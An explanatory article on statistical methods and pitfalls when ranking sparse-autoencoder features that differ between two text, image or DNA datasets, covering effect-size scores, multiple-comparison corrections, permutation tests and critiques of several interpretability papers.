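# Statistical pitfalls when comparing interpretability features across datasets

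## How do researchers find the features that differ between two datasets?

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained neural networks, start by running two collections of text through a language model. They then use a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to split the model's internal activity into tens of thousands of components called features. They make a ranked list of the features that respond more to one collection than to the other, usually with a short English label for each. These lists are used to audit training data, compare two versions of a chatbot, and look for the part of a model that represents a particular concept.

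Biologists do something similar when they measure thousands of genes in two groups of samples and rank the genes by how much they differ between the groups. Some features will always rank highest, and they can do so because of chance, text length or formatting as well as the difference the researcher had in mind.

### From text to features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers that every layer updates. The list at one chosen layer is the model's activation on the token, written $x$. In Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, $x$ has 8,192 entries. The entries are hard to interpret individually because a single entry tends to respond to many unrelated things.

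An SAE rewrites $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a much larger learned dictionary. Its encoder computes

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

and its decoder rebuilds the original as $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$. The matrices $W$ and vectors $b$ hold numbers learned in training, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most values to zero. Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ while keeping $a$ sparse, either with a penalty on the size of $a$ or by keeping only its $k$ largest entries. For the Llama SAE described below, $a$ has 65,536 entries, of which about 120 are above zero on an average token.

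A feature is one entry of this dictionary (many papers call it a latent), and the matching entry of $a$ is its activation on the token. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) define a concept as a quality, described in ordinary language, that a text may or may not have. They use "interpretable feature" only for a feature whose values track a single concept. Their examples of labelled features range from "Byzantine Empire" to "Something that ends in 'it'", so SAE features do not always match the categories a person would choose.

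The labels come from another language model. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. Researchers give the labelling model ten random phrases on which the feature is active and ten on which it is not, and ask what the active ones have in common. Until it is tested, the resulting label is a guess based on twenty phrases. Researchers can test it by having a language model mark new texts for the described concept, then measuring how well the marks agree with the feature's actual values.

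### A contrast, step by step

The running example uses two sets of 1,000 documents, A and B, and an SAE with 65,536 features. A contrast is a comparison of every feature between the two sets.

The researcher runs all 2,000 documents through a model and records the SAE activations on every token. This model can be different from the one that wrote the text. Jiang and colleagues call theirs a "reader" model and use it on the outputs of other companies' chatbots.

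Researchers have to choose what text to give the reader model. Jiang and colleagues gave it only the chatbots' responses. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) reused the method in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* but also included the prompt, because "Yes, you should do it" is a different answer depending on whether the user wanted to help a friend or hurt one. They still took activations only from the response tokens.

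Documents have different numbers of tokens, so the next step is pooling, which reduces a feature's activations over a document to one number. There are three common ways:

- Maximum pooling keeps the highest activation anywhere in the document. One strong token is enough.
- Mean pooling averages over all tokens, so a feature has to be active often, or very strongly, to score high.
- Last-token pooling keeps the value on the final token, where the model has processed everything before it.

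The choice of pooling also determines how a document's length affects its values. With max pooling, longer documents tend to have higher values because the maximum is taken over more tokens. After pooling, each document is a row of 65,536 numbers, and the whole experiment is a table of 2,000 rows.

Many researchers simplify further and record only whether the pooled value is above zero. A feature's firing frequency in a set is the share of documents where its pooled value is above zero. Researchers then score each column of the table, sort the 65,536 scores, and read the labels of the top-ranked features.

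### The scores

In datasets $A$ and $B$, a feature has firing frequencies $p_A$ and $p_B$, mean pooled activations $m_A$ and $m_B$, and standard deviations of pooled activation $s_A$ and $s_B$.

**Difference in firing frequency** is $p_A - p_B$. Jiang and colleagues use it, and it is easy to explain. But very different pairs of frequencies can give the same value. For example, 10% against 0% and 55% against 45% both give 0.10. Kempf and colleagues make the equivalent criticism of a later stage of the method, where one number combines how often a behaviour appears with how reliably it distinguishes the two models.

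**Difference in means** is $m_A - m_B$. Unlike firing frequency, it takes into account how strongly a feature activates. But features have different activation scales, so a feature with a typical activation of 20 can outrank one with a typical activation of 0.5 even if its relative change is much smaller.

The **frequency ratio** is $p_A / p_B$, often expressed as a logarithm. It is undefined when the feature never fires in B, so people add a small constant to the numerator and denominator.

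**Cohen's d** divides the difference in means by the pooled standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{m_A - m_B}{s_p}, \qquad s_p = \sqrt{\frac{(n_A-1)s_A^2 + (n_B-1)s_B^2}{n_A+n_B-2}}$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of documents. This removes the problem of scale. A $d$ of 0.5 means that the averages lie half a standard deviation apart. Textbooks call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, a primer for psychologists, warns that these benchmarks are arbitrary, and nothing suggests they suit SAE features any better.

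**Area under the ROC curve (AUC)** is the probability that a random document from A has a higher pooled value than a random document from B, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no tendency either way. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the values, a few enormous activations cannot dominate it. ROC stands for receiver operating characteristic, a plot of hits against false alarms as the threshold for calling a case positive changes. Geneticists already use the AUC to select genes, as in *Arrow plot*. The AUC is equivalent to the Wilcoxon rank test statistic, which *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* traces to a 1982 publication by Hanley and McNeil.

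The treatment of ties matters because most features are zero on most documents, so nearly all pairs tie. *Not normal*, a simulation study of effect sizes for skewed data, calculates the same probability with a formula that leaves out ties. For a rare feature, including or excluding ties gives very different answers, as the table below shows.

**Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD)** compares the whole distribution of values instead of its average. Flora, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *LatentDiff*, use it for images. For each feature they build a histogram of its activations in each dataset, $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$, and compute

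$$\mathrm{JSD}(\pi_A,\pi_B) = \tfrac12 D_{KL}(\pi_A \,\|\, \eta) + \tfrac12 D_{KL}(\pi_B \,\|\, \eta), \qquad \eta = \tfrac12(\pi_A+\pi_B)$$

where $D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\eta) = \sum \pi \log(\pi/\eta)$, summed over the bars of the histogram. The result is 0 for identical histograms and, with logarithms to base 2, 1 for histograms that do not overlap at all. JSD has no sign, so Flora and colleagues take the direction from the difference in means. That works when one dataset simply has more of something. If the two sets have the same average and a different spread, the feature can still rank high and its direction is close to a coin toss.

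Three invented features show how much the choice of score matters. To make the arithmetic easy to check, each document counts as 1 if the feature fires and 0 if it doesn't, so the difference in means equals the difference in frequency.

| Feature | Fires in A (of 1,000) | Fires in B (of 1,000) | Difference | Ratio | Cohen's d | AUC | JSD (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulleted lists | 600 | 500 | 0.100 | 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.550 | 0.0073 |
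| Apologies | 120 | 80 | 0.040 | 1.5 | 0.13 | 0.520 | 0.0032 |
| Chess openings | 6 | 1 | 0.005 | 6.0 | 0.08 | 0.503 | 0.0014 |

The ratio ranks chess openings first and bulleted lists last, and every other column gives the reverse order. Excluding ties from the AUC raises the value for chess openings from 0.503 to 0.86, based on seven documents. None of these numbers is wrong, but someone who reads only the top of the list will reach a different conclusion depending on which column it is sorted by.

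### Null hypotheses, standard errors and p-values

A score measures how big a difference is in the documents being compared, but not whether the difference would also appear in other documents from the same sources. Statistics has standard terms for this second question.

The null hypothesis is that, for this feature, A and B come from the same source, and any difference between them comes from which documents happened to land in each dataset.

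The standard error describes how much a measured number would typically move if the researcher drew fresh documents and measured again. For a difference in firing frequency it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n_B}}$$

provided that the documents are independent of each other. For the apologies feature this comes to 0.013. The observed difference of 0.040 is about three times that.

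The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. For apologies it is about 0.003. People very often misread this as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. It also applies only to a single feature that the researcher picked before looking at the data, not to one found by sorting 65,536 features.

A small p-value does not mean a large difference either, so ranking features by p-value is not the same as ranking them by effect size. With 100,000 documents on each side, firing frequencies of 12.0% and 11.5% would give a p-value of about 0.0005, which is smaller than the p-value for apologies even though the gap is only an eighth as large. The American Statistical Association made this general point in its 2016 statement on p-values. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*,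 a review of how people interpret these statistics, repeats the association's advice to report the size of an effect together with its uncertainty.

### The dataset comparison of Jiang, Sun and colleagues

Jiang and colleagues provide the most detailed worked example for text. They use Llama 3.3 70B as the reader model, with an SAE that the interpretability company Goodfire trained on layer 50 using a large collection of chatbot conversations. Of the SAE's 65,536 features, 61,521 came with labels. The rest may lack labels because Goodfire removed many features it considered harmful, which would be a problem for anyone auditing a dataset for harmful content.

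They take each feature's maximum activation across a document's tokens, then score the feature by the difference in how often it fires in the two datasets. The main text counts a document if more than one token activates the feature, while the appendix requires only one. When there are several datasets, the score is the feature's frequency in the target set minus its highest frequency in any other set, so a feature scores above zero only if it fires most often in the target set.

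The researchers first tested the method on known differences. In one test, GPT-4o rewrote 500 chatbot responses in 13 tones, and the researchers checked whether the method recovered the tone. In the other, they compared movie descriptions from one genre with 500 from outside it and checked whether the method recovered the genre. GPT-5 then compared the labels of the top five features with the right answer and gave 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for neither. The average was 0.75 for movies and 0.80 for tones.

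The individual scores behind those averages varied by tone. For "casual", the top feature was labeled "Casual/cool slang and informal speech patterns", which scored a full point. The top feature for "organized" was about transitions between questions and answers in educational content and scored half a point. For "imaginative", it was about groups gathering to share stories and scored zero.

So the method can find a large, deliberate difference, but so can a simple baseline. When GPT-5 was given the two datasets and asked to state the main difference in one sentence, it scored 0.90 on movies and 0.78 on tones. The scoring also somewhat favors the SAE, because the judge is prompted to go by the closest match when it sees several items. And this kind of test only checks for the known answer, so it can't show how many of the other entries on the list are false alarms.

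Then they turned to real differences between models. They took 1,000 chat prompts, collected responses from ten frontier models, and looked for what set Grok-4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, apart from the other nine. Here the ranking was only the start of the process:

1. Keep the 200 features with the largest differences in frequency, as long as the difference is above 0.03.
2. Write new labels for them, with ten activating and ten non-activating documents for each.
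3. Have a language model condense these into at most ten hypotheses, each describing a property of a response.
4. Have a language-model judge check every response for each property, and accept the hypothesis if the judged frequencies differ by more than one percentage point.

The main finding was that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities more often than the other nine models. For example, given a riddle about eggs in a carton that ends with a question about a basket, Grok-4 pointed out that a basket had not been mentioned before, worked through several interpretations, and invited the user to give more context.

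The main text labels some of these numbers differently from the full list. Its summary gives +20 percentage points for clarifying ambiguities and +46 for inviting interaction. In the full list, open offers of further help are at +46.3 and explicit requests for more context are at +45.6, while the entries near +20 are disclaimers (+20.4) and admissions of having missed what the user wanted (+19.3). The broad picture still holds, but the wording of a finding can change between the ranking, the hypothesis and the abstract, with each step describing the feature a little less directly.

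Relabelling addresses bad labels. The judge checks, without relying on the SAE, whether the described property is more common in one set of responses, which is a substantial safeguard. But it uses the same responses that produced the ranking, so it confirms a difference only in this sample. Kempf and colleagues added a check on 500 prompts that had not been used to generate the hypotheses.

The 0.03 cut-off applies to effect size, regardless of the standard error. With 1,000 responses in each dataset, treated as independent, a difference of 0.03 is about 1.3 standard errors for a feature that fires on half of all responses, and about four for one that fires on around 3%. The same cut-off therefore requires less statistical evidence for a common feature than for a rare one.

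The main practical argument for the method is that it uses fewer tokens. For the comparisons among frontier models, the SAE method used 3.5 million tokens, while the baselines built on language models alone used more than 25 million. The SAE method reuses stored activations for every new comparison, whereas the baselines have to process the responses again each time.

### The same idea with images and DNA

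Contrasts don't require text data. Flora and colleagues compare photographs, using an SAE on the output of CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space. CLIP gives one vector for a whole image, so no pooling is needed. They first discard the half of the features that score lowest on a measure of how consistently a feature responds to one thing, because without this filter broad concepts tended to fill the top of the ranking. They then rank the remaining features by JSD and keep the top five for each dataset.

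The test cases are deliberately hard. Both datasets might consist of dog pictures, with some dogs on surfboards in one and some with motorcycles in the other, and these distinguishing pictures can make up as little as 5% of the total. The method averaged 0.55 on a scale where 1 means the best of the five labels matches the right answer perfectly. An earlier system, which captions a sample of the images and compares the captions, averaged 0.30.

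To compute the score, Flora and colleagues set the width of the histogram bars with the Freedman–Diaconis rule, which depends on the spread of the middle half of the data. For a feature that is zero on more than three quarters of the items, that spread is zero and the rule gives no usable width. Most features of a text SAE are like this, so anyone reusing the score needs another rule for them.

In biology, researchers can start from a known concept and search for the features that respond to it. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) introduced a language model for DNA, with single DNA letters as its tokens. Goodfire trained an SAE on the model's layer 26, as described in *Interpreting Evo 2*. Nobody can look at a stretch of DNA letters and see what a feature is responding to, so automatic labels don't work. The team instead used a procedure called contrastive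 feature search, which relies on existing annotations. They averaged each feature over the stretches that biologists had marked as an example of a concept, such as protein-coding DNA, subtracted its average over the other stretches, and kept the features with the largest differences. Without the subtraction, the strongest features in a bacterium's coding DNA might be the ones that respond to bacterial DNA in general.

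Prophages are viral genomes inside bacterial ones. To find a feature for them, the team took sequences around known prophages from 100 random genomes and selected the feature with the highest difference in mean activation. They then compared the feature's activity in prophages with its activity in bacterial stretches of the same length, and scrambled parts of the DNA to see what activated it.

*Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) later used the same SAE, with mean pooling over whole regions, to look for features linked to sequences of biosecurity interest. The paper selects and plots the features on the same data, and explicitly describes the results as candidates rather than validated features, which is true of the results of any contrast at this stage.

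### Describing the data, or finding a concept

One of the photo comparisons set dogs with horses against dogs with computers. A top feature for the horse pictures was labeled "Pasture". Flora and colleagues regard this as a reasonable answer, and it is if the aim is to describe how the two sets differ, since the horse pictures have more grass in them. But it is the wrong feature for someone looking for the model's horse feature.

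The standard of success for a contrast depends on its purpose. When the purpose is to describe the data, any real difference counts, including formatting. Using the SAE method, Kempf and colleagues found that the newer of two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more pipe and hyphen characters. Those characters draw tables in Markdown, and a direct count confirmed that the share of responses with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, a change Google had not documented. Jiang and colleagues likewise found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B produced tables more often than the other models they compared, by 38 percentage points over the next model.

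The greater risk in this use is that the list omits real differences. When Kempf and colleagues compared a model with a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice, average response lengths were 68 and 496 tokens, a sevenfold difference. The SAE method missed this, but a method that looked for differences by asking a language model about pairs of responses found it.

To find the feature for a concept, researchers build A from texts that have the concept and B from texts that lack it, and hope that nothing else differs. A formatting difference is then a confound, a property other than the one of interest that also differs between the datasets and can produce the result. Jiang and colleagues mention a case from earlier work in which a feature predicted whether a human or an AI had written a text, but turned out to fire mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The feature may well describe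 a real difference in that dataset, and even a useful one. But it is very doubtful that it is the model's representation of "written by an AI", and it would probably fail on AI text with different punctuation. Researchers face the same problem when they search for features that carry out a model's reasoning.

Peng and colleagues also distinguish tasks where the concept is the output from tasks where it is the input. They argue that SAEs are strong when the concept is the output, as in finding out what predicts clicks on a headline, and note that the well-known negative results concern tasks where the concept is given. In one of these results, classifiers built on SAE features failed to beat classifiers built directly on the model's activations across 113 tasks of detecting a given concept. A researcher might therefore reasonably trust a contrast to suggest hypotheses about a dataset but hesitate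 to use its top feature as a detector.

The running example fits either purpose. If A and B each contain 1,000 responses from a different chatbot, a top-ranked feature for bulleted lists answers the question of how the chatbots' responses differ. If A contains 1,000 texts with some concept and B contains 1,000 without it, the same feature with the same score is a sign that whoever collected the texts should have matched them for layout.

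## How many features would be flagged if the datasets did not differ?

Suppose someone created datasets A and B in the running example by randomly splitting 2,000 responses from one chatbot into two sets of 1,000, so no feature truly differs between them. A researcher who doesn't know this compares them by computing a p-value for each of the 65,536 features. Each feature has a 5% chance of getting a p-value below 0.05, so about 3,277 will get one (65,536 × 0.05). All of these are false positives, and most have an English label that sounds like a finding.

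With a real SAE the count would be somewhat lower, because very rare features can't reach such small p-values. If a feature fires on five of the 2,000 documents and all five are in A, the p-value is still about 0.06.

The problem remains when some features do differ. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, gives an example with about 10,000 features, of which 100 truly differ between the groups. Even if the tests find all 100, another 495 features (5% of the remaining 9,900) are flagged by chance, so 83% of the flagged features are false positives.

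### Rankings without p-values

Many comparisons rank features by score without computing a p-value. This has the same problem, because the largest of 65,536 differences will be large even if all of them are due to chance.

Imagine that the features are independent and each fires on half of all documents. With 1,000 documents on each side, the standard error of the difference in firing frequency is

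$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 0.022$$

If the datasets do not differ, any one feature has about a 1 in 92,000 chance of showing a gap of at least 4.4 standard errors. The contrast covers 65,536 features, so there is about an even chance that at least one of them will show a gap that large. With a standard error of 0.022, the top feature will typically show a gap of about 10 percentage points (4.4 × 0.022). That is about the same as the largest gap in the table of invented features, which was 10 points for bulleted lists. With 100 documents on each side, the standard error is 0.071 and the top gap is typically about 30 points.

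A minimum effect size helps, but how much depends on how often the features fire. Jiang and colleagues kept up to 200 features with a difference above 0.03. In a two-dataset contrast where every feature fires on half the documents, about 5,900 features would clear that bar in A's favour by chance, and the 200th of them would still have a gap of six points. If every feature fired on 3% of documents, only about three would clear it. Real dictionaries contain both kinds. (In the Grok-4 comparison a feature had to beat the highest of nine other models, which is harder to do by luck.)

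### Bonferroni

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 65,536 features, the threshold becomes 0.05/65,536, or about 7.6 in ten million, which is also each null feature's chance of being flagged. The chance that at least one null feature is flagged, called the family-wise error rate, is therefore at most 65,536 times that, or 5%.

The Bonferroni correction misses some real differences. Its threshold corresponds to about 4.9 standard errors, so a feature that fires on half the documents needs a gap of 11 percentage points to be flagged with 1,000 documents on each side, and 35 with 100. The feature for bulleted lists, which fires on 600 documents in one dataset and 500 in the other, has a p-value of about 0.000006. If no feature differed, one would expect only 0.4 features in the whole dictionary to have a p-value that low. The bulleted-list feature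 is therefore a decent candidate for a real difference, but it does not pass the Bonferroni threshold.

This is probably too strict for someone who wants a list of leads to follow up, because they can tolerate a few false leads among fifty good ones.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

In 1995 Benjamini and Hochberg proposed controlling a different quantity, the false discovery rate (FDR), which is the expected share of false positives among the features declared different. Their procedure takes a list of $m$ p-values and a target rate $q$:

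1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value at rank $k$ its own threshold, $k \times q/m$.
3. Find the largest rank at which the p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Flag the feature at that rank and every feature ranked before it.

With ten features and $q$ = 5%, the thresholds go up in steps of 0.005.

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | At or below it? |
|---|---|---|---|
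| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | yes |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | yes |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.025 | no |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.030 | no |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.035 | no |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.040 | no |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.045 | no |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.050 | no |

Rank 4 is the last to pass, so the procedure keeps four features. Bonferroni uses a threshold of 0.005 for every feature and keeps two. With no correction, five features have p-values below 0.05.

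Step 3 uses the *largest* passing rank. If the third p-value were 0.016, it would miss its threshold of 0.015, but the procedure would still keep it because the fourth p-value passes.

The thresholds can rise because the procedure allows more false positives as more features are flagged. If all ten features were null, a cut-off of 0.020 would flag 0.2 of them on average, which is 5% of the total when four features are flagged.

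For the full SAE, the threshold at rank 1 is the same as Bonferroni's, the threshold at rank 2 is twice as large, and so on. The bulleted-list feature would be flagged if at least eight other features had p-values as small. If no feature truly differs, every flagged feature is a false positive, so holding the FDR at 5% means the procedure flags nothing in at least 95% of comparisons. Without correction, 3,277 features would be flagged even though none differ.

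An FDR of 5% is the share of false positives averaged over repetitions of the whole experiment. It is often misread as a cap on the share in a single list, which can be much higher. Researchers who need a guarantee about their own list can control the false discovery exceedance, which is the probability that the share of false positives exceeds a chosen limit.

### Correlated features

The discussion so far has assumed that features are independent, but SAE features aren't. A dictionary usually has several features for closely related things, and these fire on the same documents. Carlson reanalysed an experiment in which participants saw a tweet from someone opposed to defunding the police and then explained in their own words why that person had joined the campaign. In one version, the tweet indicated that the person had read an article on the subject before joining. Of 4,697 features, five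 differed between the two versions after a strict correction. All five were about articles, with labels such as "the word 'article' referring to a cited source" and "reading or encountering an article with information", so it is hard to count them as more than one finding.

Correlation between features changes how much the number of false positives varies, but not the expected number, which is still 3,277 without correction. If the features were independent, 95% of null contrasts would produce between about 3,170 and 3,390 false positives. If the features came in groups of 100 identical copies, the range would be about 2,200 to 4,400. Correlated features also tend to be flagged together. A researcher who sees a dozen related labels near the top is likely to take them as confirming each other, but a single accident of sampling could have produced them all.

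Bonferroni's guarantee holds under any correlation, although correlation makes the correction stricter than necessary. The original guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg assumes independent tests. Later work extended it to one kind of positive dependence, but Carlson argues that SAE features depend on each other in ways too complicated to assume even that. Benjamini and Yekutieli's more cautious version is valid under any dependence. It divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/65,536, which is about 11.7. This protects against a somewhat contrived worst case, but it misses many real differences.

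The alternative is to estimate the correlations from the data. Carlson does this with a bootstrap, which repeatedly gives the documents random weights and records how large the top scores get when there is no true difference. The same method can allow a few errors if the researcher limits the chance of five or more false positives to 5%, rather than the chance of any.

One application used text answers from 758 people in a survey experiment, some of whom had read an expert's explanation that blamed inflation on pent-up demand. Of the 5,420 features that fired at all, Bonferroni kept 97, the bootstrap kept 106, and the bootstrap that tolerates up to four errors kept 162. Accounting for correlation added only nine features, and relaxing the error standard added another 56. In a second experiment, where people had read news articles about inflation, the numbers were 3, 3 and 17. The guarantee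 is for large samples and small numbers of tolerated errors, but 17 features, of which probably at least 13 are real, are much more useful than three.

### Shuffling the labels

All the p-values above rely on a formula for the standard error. A permutation test replaces the formula with a simulation. The researcher keeps each document's row of 65,536 pooled values intact, shuffles the labels "A" and "B" among the documents, and computes the scores again. Any difference in the shuffled data is due to chance. After $B$ shuffles, the p-value of a feature is

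$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real data}}{B+1}$$

This is the standard formula, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) recommends it for interpretability in general. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator counts the real labelling as one of the possible ones, so the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$ rather than zero.

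A small $B$ is fine for a single question chosen in advance. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), one of the classifiers that used brain recordings to separate people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people had an AUC of 0.836. The average AUC over 100 shuffles of the labels was 0.503, and none reached 0.836, so the p-value was 1/101, or 0.0099.

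For 65,536 features, 1,000 shuffles are far too few. To reach the Bonferroni threshold, $B+1$ must be at least 65,536/0.05, so a feature needs more than 1.3 million shuffles, none of which may match its real score. With 1,000 shuffles, Benjamini–Hochberg can't flag anything either unless at least 1,310 features are tied at the smallest possible p-value.

Sometimes there are too few distinct shuffles to run more. *A Local False Discovery Rate Framework for Compound p-values* (2026) includes a gene comparison with 3 control samples and 9 treated ones. There are only 220 ways to assign those labels, so no gene can have a permutation p-value below 1/220. At a 1% error level, permutation p-values computed separately for each of the 20,989 genes gave no discoveries. The paper's own p-values, which only have to be valid on average across the genes, gave 1,222 discoveries.

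The **maximum statistic** is a simpler method. For each shuffle, the researcher records only the largest score among all the features. After 1,000 shuffles, a feature in the real data is significant if its score exceeds the 50th largest of these maxima. The chance that any null feature does so is about 5%. Comparing each feature with the largest of 65,536 chance scores already corrects for multiple comparisons, so the p-value only has to be below 0.05, and 1,000 shuffles are enough to test that.

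Shuffling also accounts for correlation between features, because it keeps each document's row of feature values intact. When each feature fires on half of the 1,000 documents in each dataset, the threshold for independent features is about 11 percentage points, the same as Bonferroni's. If the features came in groups of 100 identical copies, the threshold would drop to about 9 points, and the researcher wouldn't need to know about the copies.

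The scores should be on a common scale before anyone takes the maximum. With raw differences in frequency, features that fire on about half the documents vary the most by chance. They therefore set the threshold for every other feature, and a feature that goes from 1% to 5% won't reach it. Dividing each difference by its standard error fixes most of this.

Shuffling documents one at a time assumes that they are independent, which is not true of, for example, responses to the same prompt. A permutation test also can't detect a confound. If all the A texts happen to be in Markdown, shuffling will correctly show that the formatting features differ by more than chance. *A Negative-Control Protocol* warns that its randomisation tests don't rule out other kinds of leakage or confounding.

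### The null comparison as a routine check

A researcher who doesn't want to use these methods can still rerun the contrast on groups that differ only by chance. This takes little extra work, since the activations are already stored. The top features in this null comparison show how large the gaps can get by chance. If the top gap is 12 points in the real contrast and 9 to 11 points in repeated null comparisons, there is little to report beyond chance.

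The random groups need to be the same size as the real datasets. Splitting dataset A into random halves leaves 500 documents on each side, which raises the largest gap produced by chance from about 10 points to about 14 in the example where features fire on half the documents. Pooling A and B and randomly reassigning the documents to two groups of the original sizes avoids this.

The null comparison should include every step of the pipeline, including those that use a language model. In Jiang and colleagues' procedure, for example, the judge accepts a hypothesis on a difference of as little as just over one percentage point. For a property that appears in half of 1,000 independent responses on each side, chance produces a gap at least that large in the expected direction about a third of the time. The rate would be higher for hypotheses based on those same responses. No formula accounts for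 the language model that writes the hypotheses, but running the pipeline on null groups shows how many hypotheses it accepts when there is no real difference.

Carlson recommends the same kind of check, called a placebo test, to decide how many tolerated errors the bootstrap can handle. The researcher randomly assigns people to treatment and control, runs the procedure, and sees whether it flags more than it should. In the tweet experiment, the procedure controlled errors until the number of tolerated errors exceeded 1,700, far more than anyone would want.

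### Enkhbayar's knockoffs

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) gives one of the few direct estimates of how bad the problem is in SAE research. It concludes that only about a quarter of the most active features carry information about the task, and that naive analyses "will be dominated by false positives".

The method is called Model-X knockoffs. For every feature the researcher generates a fake one, its knockoff, without looking at the labels. The knockoffs have the same correlations with the other features as the originals do, but they carry no extra information about the label. A classifier then gets the originals and the knockoffs together. The statistic for feature $j$ is the size of the weight on the original minus the size of the weight on its knockoff:

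$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

If a feature is useless, the classifier has no reason to prefer it to its knockoff, so $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative values is then an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are flukes. For a threshold $t$, let $N_+$ be the number of features whose $W_j$ is $t$ or higher, and $N_-$ the number whose $W_j$ is $-t$ or lower. The procedure picks the smallest $t$ at which

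$$\frac{N_- + 1}{N_+} \le q$$

and selects the $N_+$ features on the positive side.

Enkhbayar applied this to Pythia-70M, a small open language model, using an SAE with 32,768 features on layer 3. The data were 4,096 sentences from movie reviews with positive or negative labels. Estimating the correlations requires more sentences than features, so the analysis kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation. At a target FDR of 10%, it selected 129 of them (25.2%). The formula implies that at most 11 features were equally far out on the negative side.

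The 129 look like a reasonable result, if the assumptions hold. The claim about the other 383 does not follow, for several reasons.

The procedure limits false positives but not false negatives, so a feature that misses the threshold may be useless or may just have a weak signal.

The knockoff test also differs from a contrast, which tests whether a feature fires differently on positive and negative reviews. The knockoff test relies on a classifier that uses all the features at once, so it tests whether a feature adds information given the other 511. If two features both respond to insults, either one may make the other redundant to the classifier, even though both fire more on negative reviews and neither would be a false positive in a contrast.

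Enkhbayar did not run the naive analysis either. The paper doesn't report how many features an uncorrected test would flag, and it has no control with shuffled labels. If the paper's figures of 129 real features and 383 null ones are right, an uncorrected test at 0.05 would flag about 19 of the null features (383 × 0.05). If it also found all 129 real ones, which is generous, about 13% of the flagged features would be false positives. False positives would make up half of the list only if the test found just 19 of the real features. Naive testing is dangerous when real differences are rare, but here about a quarter of the tested features differ. The share of false positives could easily be higher among the 32,256 features that the analysis left out, but the data don't cover those.

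Some of the supporting numbers are also weaker than they look. The paper presents as evidence of a clean separation that the average $W$ of the selected features is 5.4 times the average size of $W$ among the rejected ones. Sorting any list of numbers and cutting it near the top will produce a gap like this. The paper also describes the features with the most negative $W$ as misleading patterns that a correlation-based method would select. But useless features are expected to have negative values, which the method uses to estimate the error rate.

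The 10% is valid only if the knockoffs come from the right distribution, and Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian, or bell curve. SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. One of the top ten features was active on only 5% of the inputs. A Gaussian copy of such a feature is almost never zero, so a classifier might distinguish the feature from its copy for reasons unrelated to sentiment. It's unclear how much this matters here, and rerunning the analysis with shuffled labels would have been an easy way to find out. The result also comes from one random draw of knockoffs, and another draw would select a somewhat different set of features.

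Other SAE researchers are starting to control selection errors too. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, use Benjamini–Hochberg to select features for each task. They also point out that work like Enkhbayar's does not show how changing a selected feature affects the model's output.

### Dead salmon and untrained networks

The best-known demonstration of uncorrected testing is a 2009 neuroscience study in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis at the time tested each of the scan's many small volumes, called voxels, separately. The researchers deliberately left out the correction for multiple comparisons to show what could happen without it, and some of the salmon's voxels came out as significantly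 related to the task.

Méloux and colleagues built an equivalent for language models. They gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from movie reviews through it. They averaged the activations over each sentence and reduced each layer to its principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. Then they correlated every component in every layer with whether the review was positive. Some of the correlations had p-values below 0.05.

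Méloux and colleagues say this is the easy case. They deliberately left out the correction and don't expect the individual correlations to survive Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg. But a simple classifier trained on the same random activations also predicted sentiment with better than trivial accuracy on unseen sentences. This result isn't a multiple-comparisons error, because the random network does contain some information about sentiment.

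An untrained network's activations can reflect differences between datasets because the text itself differs. Suppose chatbot A apologises more than chatbot B, so "sorry" is more common in A. An untrained network still converts "sorry" into a different pattern of numbers from other words. An SAE trained on those patterns could well have a "sorry" feature, which would fire more often on A. Shuffling the dataset labels removes this difference, so the feature passes a permutation test, as it should, because the datasets do differ. Replacing the trained network with a random one does not remove the difference.

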